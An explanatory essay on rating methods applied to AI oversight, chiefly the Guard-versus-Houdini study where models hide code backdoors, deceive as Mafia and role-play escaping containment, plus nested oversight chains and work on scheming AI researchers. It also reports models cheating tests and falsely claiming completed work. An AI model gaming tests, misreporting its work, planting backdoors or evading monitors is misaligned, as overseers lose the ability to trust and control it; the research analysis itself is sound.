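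In Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, results depend even more on other people's choices. Players negotiate, form alliances and break them as they compete for territory. Lanctot and colleagues ranked players using 28,049 human games and tested the rankings on 3,000 others. Elo, using 21 pairwise results per game, was less accurate than a voting rule called Copeland, which roughly counts how many rivals a player beats more often than not. The researchers suggest that Copeland may do better because its scores, unlike Elo's, don't also have to predict head-to-head probabilities.

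Meta's researchers scored their Diplomacy program Cicero, which negotiates in English, by its average share of the points. In 40 online games in 2022, Cicero averaged 25.8% and its human opponents averaged 12.4%. The opponents didn't know one of the players was a program. If they had known, they might have united against it, and its score could have been much lower even though its skill was the same.

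Rowland and colleagues use α-Rank, which can handle many players and goals that only partly conflict. The method models a process that moves between all possible line-ups of strategies as one player at a time switches, usually to a strategy that gives that player a better result. Line-ups where this process spends more time rank higher. With seven players and ten strategies each, there are ten million line-ups to evaluate. The method ranks these line-ups and does not produce a rating gap between players.

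### When everyone can gain

In a purely cooperative game, the players succeed or fail together, so there is no winner. Negotiations do have better and worse results for each side, but counting the better result as a win can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose two bargaining agents each negotiate with many partners over how to divide $10, and nobody gets anything without a deal:

| Agent | Deals reached | Agent's share of each deal | Agent's average payoff | Partner's average payoff |
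|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 50% | $7 | $3.50 | $1.50 |
| Fair | 90% | $5 | $4.50 | $4.50 |

If we count a larger share as a win and a failed negotiation as a draw, the tough agent scores 75% and gets a rating 191 points above its partners. The fair agent draws every time and gets the same rating as its partners. Yet the fair agent earns more than the tough agent, and its partners earn three times as much as the tough agent's partners.

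Researchers therefore score cooperative agents by payoff, which depends heavily on the partner. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints to earn a shared score of up to 25. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues (2020) found that one type of agent scored about 24 with its training partner but only about 2.5 with agents trained separately in the same way, because each pair had invented its own conventions for hints. Training that discouraged arbitrary conventions raised the score with unfamiliar partners to about 22.

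An agent's score with unfamiliar partners still depends on which partners the researchers choose. An agent that cooperates well with other programs may confuse people, and one that does well with generous partners may be easy for selfish ones to exploit. If researchers also report the partners' payoffs, readers can see whether the agent created value or only took it from others.

### Contests without fixed rules

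Research resembles a programming contest when several laboratories race to solve the same problem and a computer can check the answer. A finishing-order model may then predict which laboratory will be first. Researchers would still have to measure the effects of time, attempts and computation for that problem, since these can change a programming rating by hundreds of points. In most research, groups choose different questions and build on one another's results. A system's value then depends partly on what it adds to a team, which we can't learn from its record as a solo competitor.

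In politics, knowing the result of every head-to-head contest may not be enough to predict an election with several candidates. Suppose 35 of 100 voters prefer B, then A, then C. Another 35 prefer C, then A, then B, and the other 30 put A first. A would beat either rival by 65 votes to 35, a gap of 108 rating points. But if all three stand and each person votes for their favourite, A comes last with 30 votes. To forecast how a very capable AI system would do in such a contest, we would also need to know which rivals it would face and whether they would unite against it.

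## Oversight as a game between two rated players

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats the supervision of AI as a two-player game, which avoids the complications of many-sided contests. Scalable oversight means methods by which weaker overseers, human or AI, supervise stronger AI systems. In the game, an overseer called the Guard plays against Houdini, a system that tries to defeat oversight. One wins and the other loses, so the rating gap between them gives the probability that oversight succeeds.

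The researchers wanted a number because other dangerous technologies have numerical safety standards, while most arguments that weak AI systems could supervise strong ones had been qualitative. In the United States, civilian aircraft must have a fatality rate below one per 100,000 flight hours, and nuclear reactors must keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Standards this strict require very large Elo leads. A Guard that fails in only one game out of 100,000 needs a lead of 2,000 points, because every 400 points multiplies its odds of winning by ten.

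A Guard may also want to get useful work out of Houdini, but a win or a loss doesn't measure how much work got done, so a Guard that rejected everything would look safe even though it got no useful work.

### Two ratings for every model

Engels and colleagues had 14 language models play one another as both Guard and Houdini. Each pairing played repeatedly, because the result can vary with the question or piece of code and with the randomness in the models' output. The share of games each Guard won against each Houdini gives a 14 × 14 table of win rates.

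Each model gets one rating as Guard, for catching deception, and another as Houdini, for deceiving, because a model that is good at one may be bad at the other. The Elo formula converts the gap between a Guard's rating and a Houdini's rating into the Guard's chance of winning.

The researchers used maximum likelihood to fit 28 ratings to the 196 win rates, and repeated the fit on resampled results to estimate the uncertainty.

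An invented example with only two models shows how this works. The table gives the Guard's win rates, with the fitted ratings in brackets:

| | Weak model as Houdini (0) | Strong model as Houdini (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model as Guard (200) | 76% | 64% |
| Strong model as Guard (400) | 91% | 85% |

The strong model is rated 200 points higher than the weak one as Guard, but only 100 points higher as Houdini. The gap between a model's own Guard and Houdini ratings gives its win rate against a copy of itself. The weak model's Guard rating is 200 points above its Houdini rating, so it wins 76% of its games as Guard against a copy.

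Additivity can fail even though Guards never play Guards, which rules out rock-paper-scissors cycles. Additivity requires the strong Guard to be better than the weak one by the same number of points against every Houdini. If the strong Guard won only 64% of its games against the strong Houdini, it would be 200 points better than the weak Guard against one opponent and no better against the other, and no set of ratings would fit all four results. A Houdini that had trained against one particular Guard could easily cause this, as the Go adversary did with KataGo.

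### From general Elo to domain Elo

A model's domain Elo is its rating in one role of one game. To find out how domain Elo depends on capability, Engels and colleagues plotted it against general Elo. They took each model's general Elo from Chatbot Arena, a voting site now called Arena. The 14 models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B at 1,103 to a version of GPT-4o at 1,377. That 274-point gap means voters should prefer the strongest model's answer to the weakest's about 83% of the time.

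This is a fairly narrow range, and the leading models on Arena are now rated above 1,500. Eleven of the 14 models came from Google or Meta, and several were different sizes or versions of the same design, so they provide less independent evidence than 14 unrelated models would. No people played, so the results can't place human overseers on the scale.

The researchers expected the relationship between general and domain Elo to have three parts. Below some level of general Elo, g₁, a model can't really play the game, and small improvements make no difference. Above g₁, its domain Elo rises in a straight line. At a higher level, g₂, it can't play any better, and the line becomes flat again. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe will always draw, however intelligent they are otherwise. In symbols:

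domain Elo = L, if g is at most g₁

domain Elo = L + α × (g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂

domain Elo = L + α × (g₂ − g₁), if g is at least g₂

Here g is the model's general Elo, L is the height of the lower plateau and α (alpha) is the slope. The researchers call this curve a Double ReLU. A ReLU returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged, and subtracting one ReLU from another produces the curve's two bends.

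If g₁ is 1,150, g₂ is 1,300, α is 2 and L is 0, a model with a general Elo of 1,100 has a domain Elo of 0. Its domain Elo is 2 × 50 = 100 at a general Elo of 1,200, and 300 at a general Elo of 1,300 or above.

Both scales use the factor of 400, so with a slope of 1, an extra 100 points on Arena multiply a player's odds of winning the oversight game by 1.78, just as they multiply its odds of winning a vote. With a slope of 0.5, they multiply the odds in the oversight game by 1.33, and with a slope of 2, by 3.16.

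Arena ratings measure which answers people like, and this is an imperfect substitute for capability. Random error in the ratings makes the fitted slopes too shallow. For these 14 models, errors with a standard deviation of 40 points would reduce the slopes by about a quarter. Guard and Houdini slopes would shrink together, so we could still tell which was steeper. An error that favours certain skills would be a bigger problem. For example, voters may reward a persuasive style, and persuasion also helps in some of the oversight games, so those games could show steeper slopes than they would against a better measure of capability.

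### Choosing how many bends to fit

The models in a test may not cover all three parts of the curve. Engels and colleagues therefore compared four shapes for each set of ratings: a straight line, a line with a lower plateau, a line with an upper plateau, and the full Double ReLU. A curve with more bends always fits at least as well, even if the bends only follow noise. To allow for this, they used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which charges a penalty for every number that the fit has to estimate:

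AIC = 2 × (k − ln(likelihood))

Here k is how many numbers the curve has, and the likelihood is how probable the data are under the best curve of that shape. The shape with the lowest AIC wins. An extra number has to raise the logarithm of the likelihood by more than 1 to pay for itself. Some invented values show the trade-off:

| Shape | k | ln(likelihood) | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | −60.0 | 124.0 |
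| Flat, then rising | 3 | −58.5 | 123.0 |
| Rising, then flat | 3 | −59.8 | 125.6 |
| Flat, rising, flat | 4 | −58.2 | 124.4 |

The curve with a lower plateau has the lowest AIC here, although the full Double ReLU fits slightly better. The margin is small, and 14 models are few for this method. A standard correction for small samples adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the AIC, where n is the number of data points, here 14. With this correction, the straight line would score 125.1 and the curve with a lower plateau 125.4, which would reverse the result.

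The criterion also can't detect a plateau that none of the models has reached. A straight line through models rated between 1,103 and 1,377 doesn't show whether the trend continues to 1,500 or flattens at 1,400.

### Counting to 21

The researchers first tried the Double ReLU on a simple game where all three of its parts should appear. In Counting-to-21, two players take turns saying one to four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. For instance, if the opponent says three numbers, the first player replies with two, so each pair of turns adds five.

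Each language model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played one another. As expected, ratings were low and flat among the weakest models, because their programs often made illegal moves or ignored the rules. Ratings then rose roughly in a straight line and levelled off among the strongest models, whose programs played the winning strategy. These models had higher ratings as first player than as second, as they should in a game that the first player can always win.

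A few models with low Arena ratings did much better as first player than the curve predicts. Engels and colleagues suspect that the Arena ratings cause this mismatch, since some models may produce answers that people like better without being more intelligent.

This test supports the general shape of the curve, but the slope may not show gradual improvement in play. A program either contains the winning strategy or doesn't, so the curve could rise in the middle because a growing share of models find the strategy, while hardly any programs play moderately well. The height of the upper plateau is also doubtful, because no finite rating fits a program that wins every game as first player.

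Counting-to-21 shows why saturation matters for oversight. Once both players play perfectly, more intelligence doesn't change the result, which depends only on the rules. If a real oversight task saturated in the same way, the Guard's success rate would stay fixed at a level determined by the task, which could be 99% or 1%.

### Four oversight games

The same researchers then tested four games that resemble oversight more closely:

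| Game | Guard | Houdini | Guard's slope | Houdini's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers | One hidden Mafia member | Rising, steeper | Rising |
| Debate | Judge | Debaters | Rising | Nearly flat |
| Backdoor Code | Code reviewer | Programmer who hides a flaw | Nearly flat | Steep |
| Wargames | Side that tries to contain an AI | AI that tries to escape | Rising, steeper | Rising |

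The slopes are uncertain because the models are few and close together. If the domain ratings scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 50 points, the standard error of a slope is about 0.17, so a true slope of 0.5 could be estimated as 0.2 or 0.8. The large contrasts in Debate and Backdoor Code are therefore more informative than small differences between slopes.

In Mafia, the villagers don't know which player is the Mafia. Every night, the Mafia removes a villager. Every day, the remaining players talk in three rounds and vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia, and the Mafia wins if only one villager is left.

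Both roles improved with general Elo, and the Guards improved faster. Engels and colleagues conclude that extra intelligence helps more with detecting deception than with deceiving. Another possible reason is that five villagers play against one Mafia member, so a better Guard model improves five players at once. The researchers tested only this set-up and note that the slopes could change with several Mafia members, villagers of mixed ability, or extra roles such as a doctor or police officer.

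Guessing also works surprisingly well in Mafia. Suppose each vote removes a player at random, and the first night comes before the first vote. Four villagers and the Mafia are then left to vote, and they remove the Mafia with a probability of 1/5. If they miss, the next vote has two villagers and the Mafia, and a probability of 1/3. The villagers' total chance is

1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 47%

If the first vote comes before the first night, villagers who vote at random win 37.5% of the time. The researchers say that random players almost never win any of the games except Debate, but this seems too strong for villagers. A Guard that understands nothing would do much worse than chance only if the Mafia could steer its votes, so weak Guards may look better than they are.

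In Debate, two debaters argue opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and the judge then decides who is right. The researchers took 20 questions from each of four collections. Their main results come from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Better judges chose the right side more often, while the strength of the debaters made little difference.

Both debaters count as Houdini, although one of them is defending the truth, so a stronger Houdini argues both the honest and the dishonest case better. A flat slope may mean that these two improvements cancel out, and it doesn't show that a more capable liar is no more dangerous. The slope for judges may rise simply because a stronger model is more likely to know the answer before the debate starts, rather than because it weighs arguments better. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare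 each judge's accuracy with and without the debate.

Twenty questions are also a small sample. If each pair of models debated each question once, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of 11 percentage points, or about 78 Elo points. If results against 14 opponents were independent, they would reduce the error in a judge's rating to about 21 points, but they aren't independent because all the debates use the same questions.

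### When a better rating doesn't mean better hiding

Backdoor Code is the game that worried the researchers most. Houdini edits a program to contain a hidden flaw, and the Guard reviews the code. Houdini wins only if its entry works as the rules require and the Guard misses the flaw. Guards had higher ratings than Houdinis throughout the range of models tested. But Houdini's rating rose steeply with general Elo while the Guard's hardly changed, so a straight-line forecast predicts that Houdini will overtake the Guard at some higher general Elo.

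However, stronger Houdinis won more often because they produced more working entries, and their flaws were no better hidden. Two separate steps determine Houdini's chance of winning:

P(Houdini wins) = P(the entry works) × P(the Guard misses the flaw)

Suppose the Guard always misses the flaws in half of working entries. A weak Houdini that produces a working entry 10% of the time wins 5% of games, and a stronger one that produces a working entry 40% of the time wins 20%. The stronger Houdini's odds of winning are 1:4 instead of 1:19, so it rates 271 Elo points higher, although both hide flaws equally well.

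In this example, Houdini's rating would stop rising once every entry works. Houdini would then win 50% of games, a gain of another 241 points, and could go higher only by getting better at hiding flaws. A straight line fitted to the early part of the rise would predict that Houdini soon wins nearly every game. The steep slope is therefore good evidence that capable models make fewer programming mistakes, but poor evidence about how well reviewers would do against a system that no longer makes them.

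### A role-played escape

In the fourth game, Wargames, each round represents a month at a fictional company close to building artificial general intelligence. Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape human control, the Guard tries to contain it, and a third language model narrates and referees. Both roles improved as general Elo rose, but Guards improved more for each point of Elo, and their results were less scattered around the fitted line.

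The result depends on what the narrator finds plausible. A convincing plan may succeed in the story even if it would fail in reality, or the reverse, and nobody can check the ruling as they could check a move in chess. Engels and colleagues point out that planning an escape or a containment in a story is quite different from carrying it out.

The researchers also tried to make stronger Houdinis do better by limiting players to five actions and telling the narrator to be strict. They published the results from this version. The changes made little difference, so the shallow Houdini slope doesn't depend on those two rules. But the narrator was a language model in both versions.

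A further weakness of all four games is that the researchers prompted the models to act as Houdini. They couldn't train them to do so because several are proprietary. Claude 3.5 Haiku often refused to take part in Wargames, so they left it out of that game. Other models may have complied without deceiving as well as they could, which would lower their ratings without any refusal. A Houdini rating therefore reflects both how well a model can deceive and how fully it complies with an instruction to do so. The researchers acknowledge that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial model could do.

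Models' willingness to deceive could also distort the slopes. If developers train their most capable models more carefully against deception, those models will do worse as Houdini than expected from their general Elo, and the slope will look too shallow. A system that deceived for its own reasons might not have this handicap.

### Which side gains from more capability

If a Guard's domain Elo is D points above that of a Houdini with the same general Elo, and the slopes are straight lines, then against a Houdini with X more points of general Elo

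Guard's lead = D − (Houdini's slope × X)

Suppose D is 200 points and Houdini's slope is 0.5. The Guard wins 76% of games against a Houdini of equal general Elo. If Houdini is 200 points ahead on Arena, the Guard's lead shrinks to 100 points and it wins 64% of games, the same rate as in the two-model example above.

The Guard's own slope matters when the Guard improves too. If both players gain 100 points of general Elo, the Guard's lead changes by

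100 × (Guard's slope − Houdini's slope)

Equal progress on both sides favours the Guard in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where the Guard's slope is steeper, but it favours Houdini in Backdoor Code. For example, if the Guard starts 300 points ahead and Houdini's slope exceeds the Guard's by 1.5, the lead disappears once both have gained 200 points of general Elo.

An overseer whose capability stays the same gets no benefit from a steep Guard slope. People are probably the most important example, at least if they work without better tools. If Houdini's slope is positive, each improvement in the AI reduces the human's chance of winning, even in a game where Guard's slope is steeper. Guard's slope is steeper in Wargames, but the researchers estimate that oversight there would succeed only about 10% of the time at a 400-point gap, which is larger than any gap between the models they tested.

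A steep Guard slope increases the disadvantage of using a weak overseer. Replacing a Guard with one that has 200 fewer points of general Elo lowers the Guard's Elo in the game by 300 points if the slope is 1.5, but by only 40 if the slope is 0.2. A flat slope therefore helps people who want to use a cheap or trusted model as the overseer, provided that the Guard starts with a large enough lead.

Engels and colleagues recommend oversight tasks in which the Guard's line has a higher intercept than Houdini's and a steep slope, while Houdini's slope is shallow. The intercept is a line's value at a general Elo of zero, an arbitrary point on the Arena scale far below any model in the test. If the slopes differ, the Guard could have the higher intercept and still be behind at a general Elo of 1,300. Comparing the two lines at the general Elo of the systems that will play is safer.

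### What the debate studies add

Other researchers have measured oversight without giving both sides a rating. Most have studied debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. They hoped that a human could judge an argument between two AI systems more capable than the human, because lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that early experiments on reading comprehension often found that debate didn't make judges more accurate than simpler methods did.

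Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that judges reached more truthful answers when researchers optimised the debaters to be more persuasive. Kenton (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the gain was smaller than in earlier studies.

In the Guard and Houdini model, these results imply a negative Houdini slope. Houdini wins a debate when the judge is wrong, so if stronger debaters lead to better judgments, Houdini's rating falls as its general Elo rises. The slope in Debate was nearly zero, which is compatible with a small negative effect. If judges' accuracy rose from 70% to 75%, Houdini's rating would fall by only 44 points, a change that could easily go undetected with only 20 questions.

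Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with consultancy, where a single AI argues to the judge for one answer. When the AI systems could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy. Earlier studies had assigned the answers, as Engels and colleagues did. Assigning answers makes wins easy to count, but it requires one model to argue for something false. Jiang and colleagues cite findings that language models often refuse to do this, and that they argue better for what they believe. The honest side may therefore win partly because its opponent is bad at arguing for a false answer.

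Much of the older evidence also comes from games where the debaters could read a text and the judge couldn't. Jiang and colleagues argue that hiding a text from the judge poorly imitates a capability gap. A judge without the text can still notice that an argument contradicts itself, whereas a capability gap may leave a judge unable to follow a sophisticated argument even with all the facts. When judges could see the same material as the debaters, debate sometimes did worse than asking the judge for an answer without one.

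Jiang and colleagues therefore tested judges on expert-level questions that the debaters were better able to answer. They studied cases where two AI consultants disagreed and at least one was right. In ordinary debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, about as often as if they had picked one of the two consultants at random.

The researchers then tried a method they call disagreement resolution, in which the consultants no longer have to defend their first answers. They look for the crux, the claim or step that causes their disagreement, and may change their minds after each exchange. If they agree, the judge mostly has to check their shared answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method. If we treat a correct judgment as a win for the judge, the new rules raised the judge's rating by about 91 Elo points. With a Guard slope of 1, a judge would need 91 more points of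 general Elo to get the same improvement, which is a third of the range that Engels and colleagues tested.

Jiang and colleagues also explain why the judge's ability matters less under their rules. Ignoring occasional slips by the judge, its accuracy is

P(consultants agree on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × q

where q is the judge's chance of picking the right side when the consultants still disagree. Suppose they agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 25% and remain divided in 25%. If q is 50%, the judge is right in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% in ordinary debate, where the consultants always remain divided. If q rises to 80%, ordinary debate reaches 80% but disagreement resolution only 70%.

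A weak judge does better when the consultants can settle their disagreement, but a strong judge may do better when they have to keep arguing. In Elo terms, letting consultants settle gives a weak Guard a higher rating but makes the Guard's rating rise more slowly as its capability increases.

But this method has no real Houdini, because Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that a dishonest model would threaten both debate and disagreement resolution. Two deceptive consultants could agree on a wrong answer, which the judge would probably accept. The 91 points therefore measure how much honest experts can help a weaker judge, not the judge's lead over an opponent.

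It is also unclear whether general capability is the right measure for every kind of overseer. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) found no detectable relationship between the capability of nine language models and how well they performed as safety monitors, but a sample that small could have revealed only a large effect.

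## Splitting a capability gap into a chain of overseers

A weak overseer may do badly against a much stronger system but reasonably well against one only slightly stronger. Nested scalable oversight is meant to exploit this. A trusted AI model oversees a stronger, untrusted one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, and so on until the chain reaches the system people want to use. Rohin Shah and colleagues call this process bootstrapping.

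Intermediate players also help measure large chess gaps, but in a chain of overseers every step has to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 59% of the time. Splitting the gap makes each step easier but adds steps that can fail, and we can compare the two effects with the Elo formula.

### The chain formula

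Engels and colleagues extended their Guard and Houdini games to chains of this kind. Let D be the general Elo gap between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and let d be how far the final Houdini's rating in the oversight game exceeds the first Guard's. Suppose both slopes are 1, so an extra point of general Elo adds one point to a player's rating in either role.

A Houdini with the same general Elo as the first Guard is then D points weaker at the game than the final Houdini. Its game rating minus the first Guard's is d − D, so the Guard has an advantage of D − d points when the two players are equally capable.

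If we split the gap into n equal steps, each Houdini is D/n points more capable than its Guard, so its lead in the game is d − D + D/n. The lead is the same at every step, because both roles improve at the same rate along the chain. The Guard's chance of winning one step comes from the Elo formula, and raising it to the power n gives the chance of winning them all:

P(chain succeeds) = (1 + 10^((d − D + D/n)/400))^(−n)

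Suppose D is 500 and d is 300. The Guard then has an advantage of 200 points over an equally capable Houdini.

| Steps | Guard's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | −50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | +33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | +75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |

Two steps are best here, but they only raise the success rate from 15.1% to 18.4%. A 50-point error in d matters more than the number of steps, and an error of that size is not large for game ratings estimated from 14 language models. If d is 350 instead of 300, two steps succeed 13.0% of the time, and if d is 250, 25.0% of the time.

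Nesting helps far more when D is 1,500 and d is 0, so that the final Houdini is much more capable than the first Guard but no better at the game. Oversight succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 97.4% with two, 99.1% with three and 99.6% with nine, so most of the improvement comes from the first extra step.

These high success rates assume, very generously, that a Guard has a 1,500-point advantage, which means it would lose to an equally capable Houdini only about once in 5,600 games. Even then, the nine-step chain fails about once in 240 attempts. That is far more often than the limit of one in 10,000 per year for core damage in nuclear reactors, although the two rates measure different things.

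### When extra steps hurt

If d equals D, neither role has an advantage when the players are equally capable. In that case, with a general gap of 500 points, one step succeeds 5.3% of the time, two steps 3.7% and three steps 2.1%. The Guard is weaker than Houdini at every step, so it has less than a 50% chance of winning each game, and a longer chain requires more wins.

This happens whatever the size of the gap. Let x be the final Houdini's odds of beating the first Guard. One step then succeeds with probability 1/(1 + x). If we split the gap in two, Houdini's odds at each step are √x, so both steps succeed with probability 1/(1 + √x)². But

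(1 + √x)² = 1 + x + 2√x

which is always larger than 1 + x, so two steps are always worse than one. Longer chains make the denominator larger still.

In this model, then, nesting pays only where the overseer's role is favoured, and a slight advantage may not be enough. With both slopes equal to 1, the chain formula gives the smallest advantage at which two steps beat one:

| General gap between first Guard and final Houdini | Advantage the Guard needs at equal capability |
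|---|---|
| 274 points | 416 points |
| 400 points | 174 points |
| 500 points | 112 points |
| 1,000 points | 21 points |

Two oversight steps never work better than one when the general gap is below about 241 points, however large the Guard's advantage. The 14 models in the study span 274 points, so even the gap between the weakest and the strongest would barely be large enough for nesting to help.

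Engels and colleagues couldn't find a general formula for the best number of steps, so they tried every number from 1 to 20 and worked out three special cases for slopes of 1:

- As the game becomes extremely favourable to the Guard, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, or D/174. For a gap of 1,500 points this is 8.63, so in practice nine steps.
- As the game becomes extremely favourable to Houdini, a single step is best.
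- When d equals D, a single step is also best.

The first result comes from a trade-off, because adding steps makes failure at each step less likely but gives the chain more places to fail. When failures are rare, the chain's chance of failure is roughly the number of steps, n, times the chance at each step. The two effects balance when each step covers 174 points, which multiplies Houdini's odds by e, or about 2.72.

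For other slopes, the researchers found a similar boundary numerically. A single step is best if d is greater than D times the average of the Guard's and Houdini's slopes.

The paper also reports that a larger D makes oversight easier if d stays the same. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because it assumes that the final Houdini is more capable in general but no better at the game. Houdinis near the first Guard's level must then be weaker, so the chain has an easier start.

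But when developers build a more capable system and the oversight game stays the same, d normally rises along with D. Suppose the Guard keeps its 200-point advantage and the general gap doubles from 500 to 1,000 points. The best chain now has four steps instead of two, which is equivalent to completing the original chain twice, so its success rate falls from 18.4% to 3.4%.

### Forecasts for the four oversight games

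Engels and colleagues used the slopes and intercepts from their four games to calculate the success rate of the best chain when the final Houdini has 400 more points of general Elo than the first Guard. The success rate was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is much higher than the others', but it is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. It also can't fall much as the gap grows, because the debaters' ratings barely rise with capability and the developers can always choose a single step. Engels and colleagues write in a summary of the study that success falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, but the paper's curve for Debate settles near 50%.

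The forecast uses TruthfulQA and might differ for other questions. On BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions, the ratings of both judges and debaters stayed mostly flat as capability increased. If a more capable judge is no better at judging, using a chain to reach one has no benefit.

The best number of steps also differs between games. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number rises with the gap, because the Guard's rating rises faster than Houdini's and later Guards have a larger advantage. Backdoor Code has a "Goldilocks zone", a range of gaps where two steps are best. For larger gaps, a single step is best again, because Houdini's rating rises faster than the Guard's in this game and the later steps of a long chain would favour Houdini.

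### Lines that run past the data

A 400-point gap is larger than any gap between the models that played. The forecasts assume that the fitted lines continue straight beyond the data and that neither role reaches a ceiling.

In the Backdoor Code games that the models played, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards. The forecast 10% success rate for a 400-point gap comes from extending Houdini's steep line to untested models. If that line flattens once nearly every entry works, as suggested in the previous section, the forecast is too pessimistic, at least for this kind of code.

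Researchers could now check the forecasts directly. The leading models on Arena are rated above 1,500, about 400 points above the weakest model in the study, if the scale hasn't shifted since. Playing these models against the original 14 would show whether the lines stay straight. For the much larger gaps in the 1,500-point example, the choice between a logistic and a normal curve would also matter a lot.

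A ceiling on Guards' skill can make nesting less likely to succeed than a single step. In the example with a 500-point general gap and a 200-point advantage, the second Guard would be 250 points better at the game than the first without a ceiling. If no Guard can be more than 100 points better than the first, the second Guard's chance of beating the final Houdini falls from 42.9% to 24.0%. The two-step chain then succeeds 10.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for a single step.

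Engels and colleagues argue that they can ignore plateaus when finding the best number of steps. They show that if the first Guard or the final Houdini is on a plateau, either a single step is best or the problem reduces to a chain on the sloped part of the curve. But their cases don't cover a chain like this one, where the first Guard and final Houdini are both on the slope and a Guard in the middle reaches its ceiling.

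The formula also uses steps of equal size. Equal steps work best when the slopes are equal, but developers can't always achieve them because a new model may be much better than the last one. If the 500-point gap is split into one step of 100 points and another of 400, the success rate falls from 18.4% with equal steps to 15.4%, almost the same as with a single step.

### Dependent steps and shared mistakes

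Multiplying the success rates is correct only if the steps are independent. Suppose each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time. If they are independent, the chain succeeds 81% of the time. Dependence can raise that rate to 90% if the same conditions make both steps succeed or both fail. But dependence can also lower it. The first Guard might often approve a model with a minor fault that makes it a worse overseer. If the second step succeeds only 70% of the time after the first has succeeded, the chain succeeds 63% of the time. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependencies between steps could compound errors or reduce them.

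Shared mistakes are a clearer danger within a single step, when an overseer combines several pieces of evidence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a chain in which AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next generation is safe. Agent 0 helps to show that Agent 1 isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Agent 1 then does the same for Agent 2, and so on.

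They imagine that one agent writes ten papers, each with some evidence that its successor isn't scheming. Suppose, for example, that there is a 50% chance of scheming before anyone reads the papers, and that each paper doubles the odds against it. Ten independent papers would raise those odds to 1,024 to 1, leaving less than a 0.1% chance of scheming. But if all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, together they may be worth no more than one paper, which would leave the odds at 2 to 1 and the chance of scheming at about 33%.

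Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with AI researchers than with human ones. Copies of one agent share their weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval also removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. An agent can produce far more papers than a person, and a reader may have to trace hidden connections between hundreds of them. These connections can change suddenly. For instance, a new agent that learns to manipulate its own training would undermine every earlier result that assumed it couldn't.

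In the oversight games, a referee or a test determines who won. Developers of a real chain might never find out that a step had failed, and would then use the faulty model to approve the next one. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most fields correct mistakes through trial and error, but deploying a misaligned AI could be catastrophic before anyone noticed the mistake.

### Promoting the system that was just overseen

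The chain formula also assumes that a system can be trusted as an overseer as soon as the Guard overseeing it wins. This is a strange assumption for some of the games. In Backdoor Code, the Guard can win by finding a flaw that the system playing Houdini planted, which would give a developer good reason to keep that system away from any oversight job. Yet in the chain, the same system becomes the next Guard, with the full Guard rating expected from its general Elo.

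What is missing is a step that turns an overseen system into a reliable overseer. Suppose this works with probability t each time. A chain of n steps has n − 1 such conversions, so its success rate becomes

P(chain succeeds) × t^(n−1)

In the example with a 500-point gap, two steps beat one only if t is above 82%. The effect is even larger in the 1,500-point example, where the original formula favours nine steps:

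| Steps | Success if every conversion works | Success if 95% of conversions work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 89.4% |
| 9 | 99.6% | 66.1% |

If each conversion has a 5% chance of failing, the best number of steps falls from nine to two. Nobody knows the real value of t, and it probably depends on how developers train the system after catching its mistakes.

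Some evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes results from 2023 in which the strong models did better than their weak supervisors, though not on every task. Training models in a chain strengthened the effect. These results are encouraging for capability, but a model can learn to answer correctly without becoming honest about its successors. Engels and colleagues suggest that researchers could treat this kind of training as another oversight game and calculate ratings for it, but they didn't do so themselves.

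An overseer can also be unreliable without planning to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, when coding tasks were impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They conclude that if the next agent will also do safety research, an assessment of it has to estimate both the probability that it isn't scheming and the probability that people can judge its research well enough to assess the agent after it.

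### More time for the overseer

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called the study's results "slightly reassuring" in *Import AI 411* (Clark, 2025). He emphasised how many actions each side can take, which the formula leaves out. He thought that even a "dumb" guard could supervise a genius if the guard took 100 actions for every one the genius took. He suggested limiting how fast the stronger system can act and keeping its supervisors from falling too far behind in capability.

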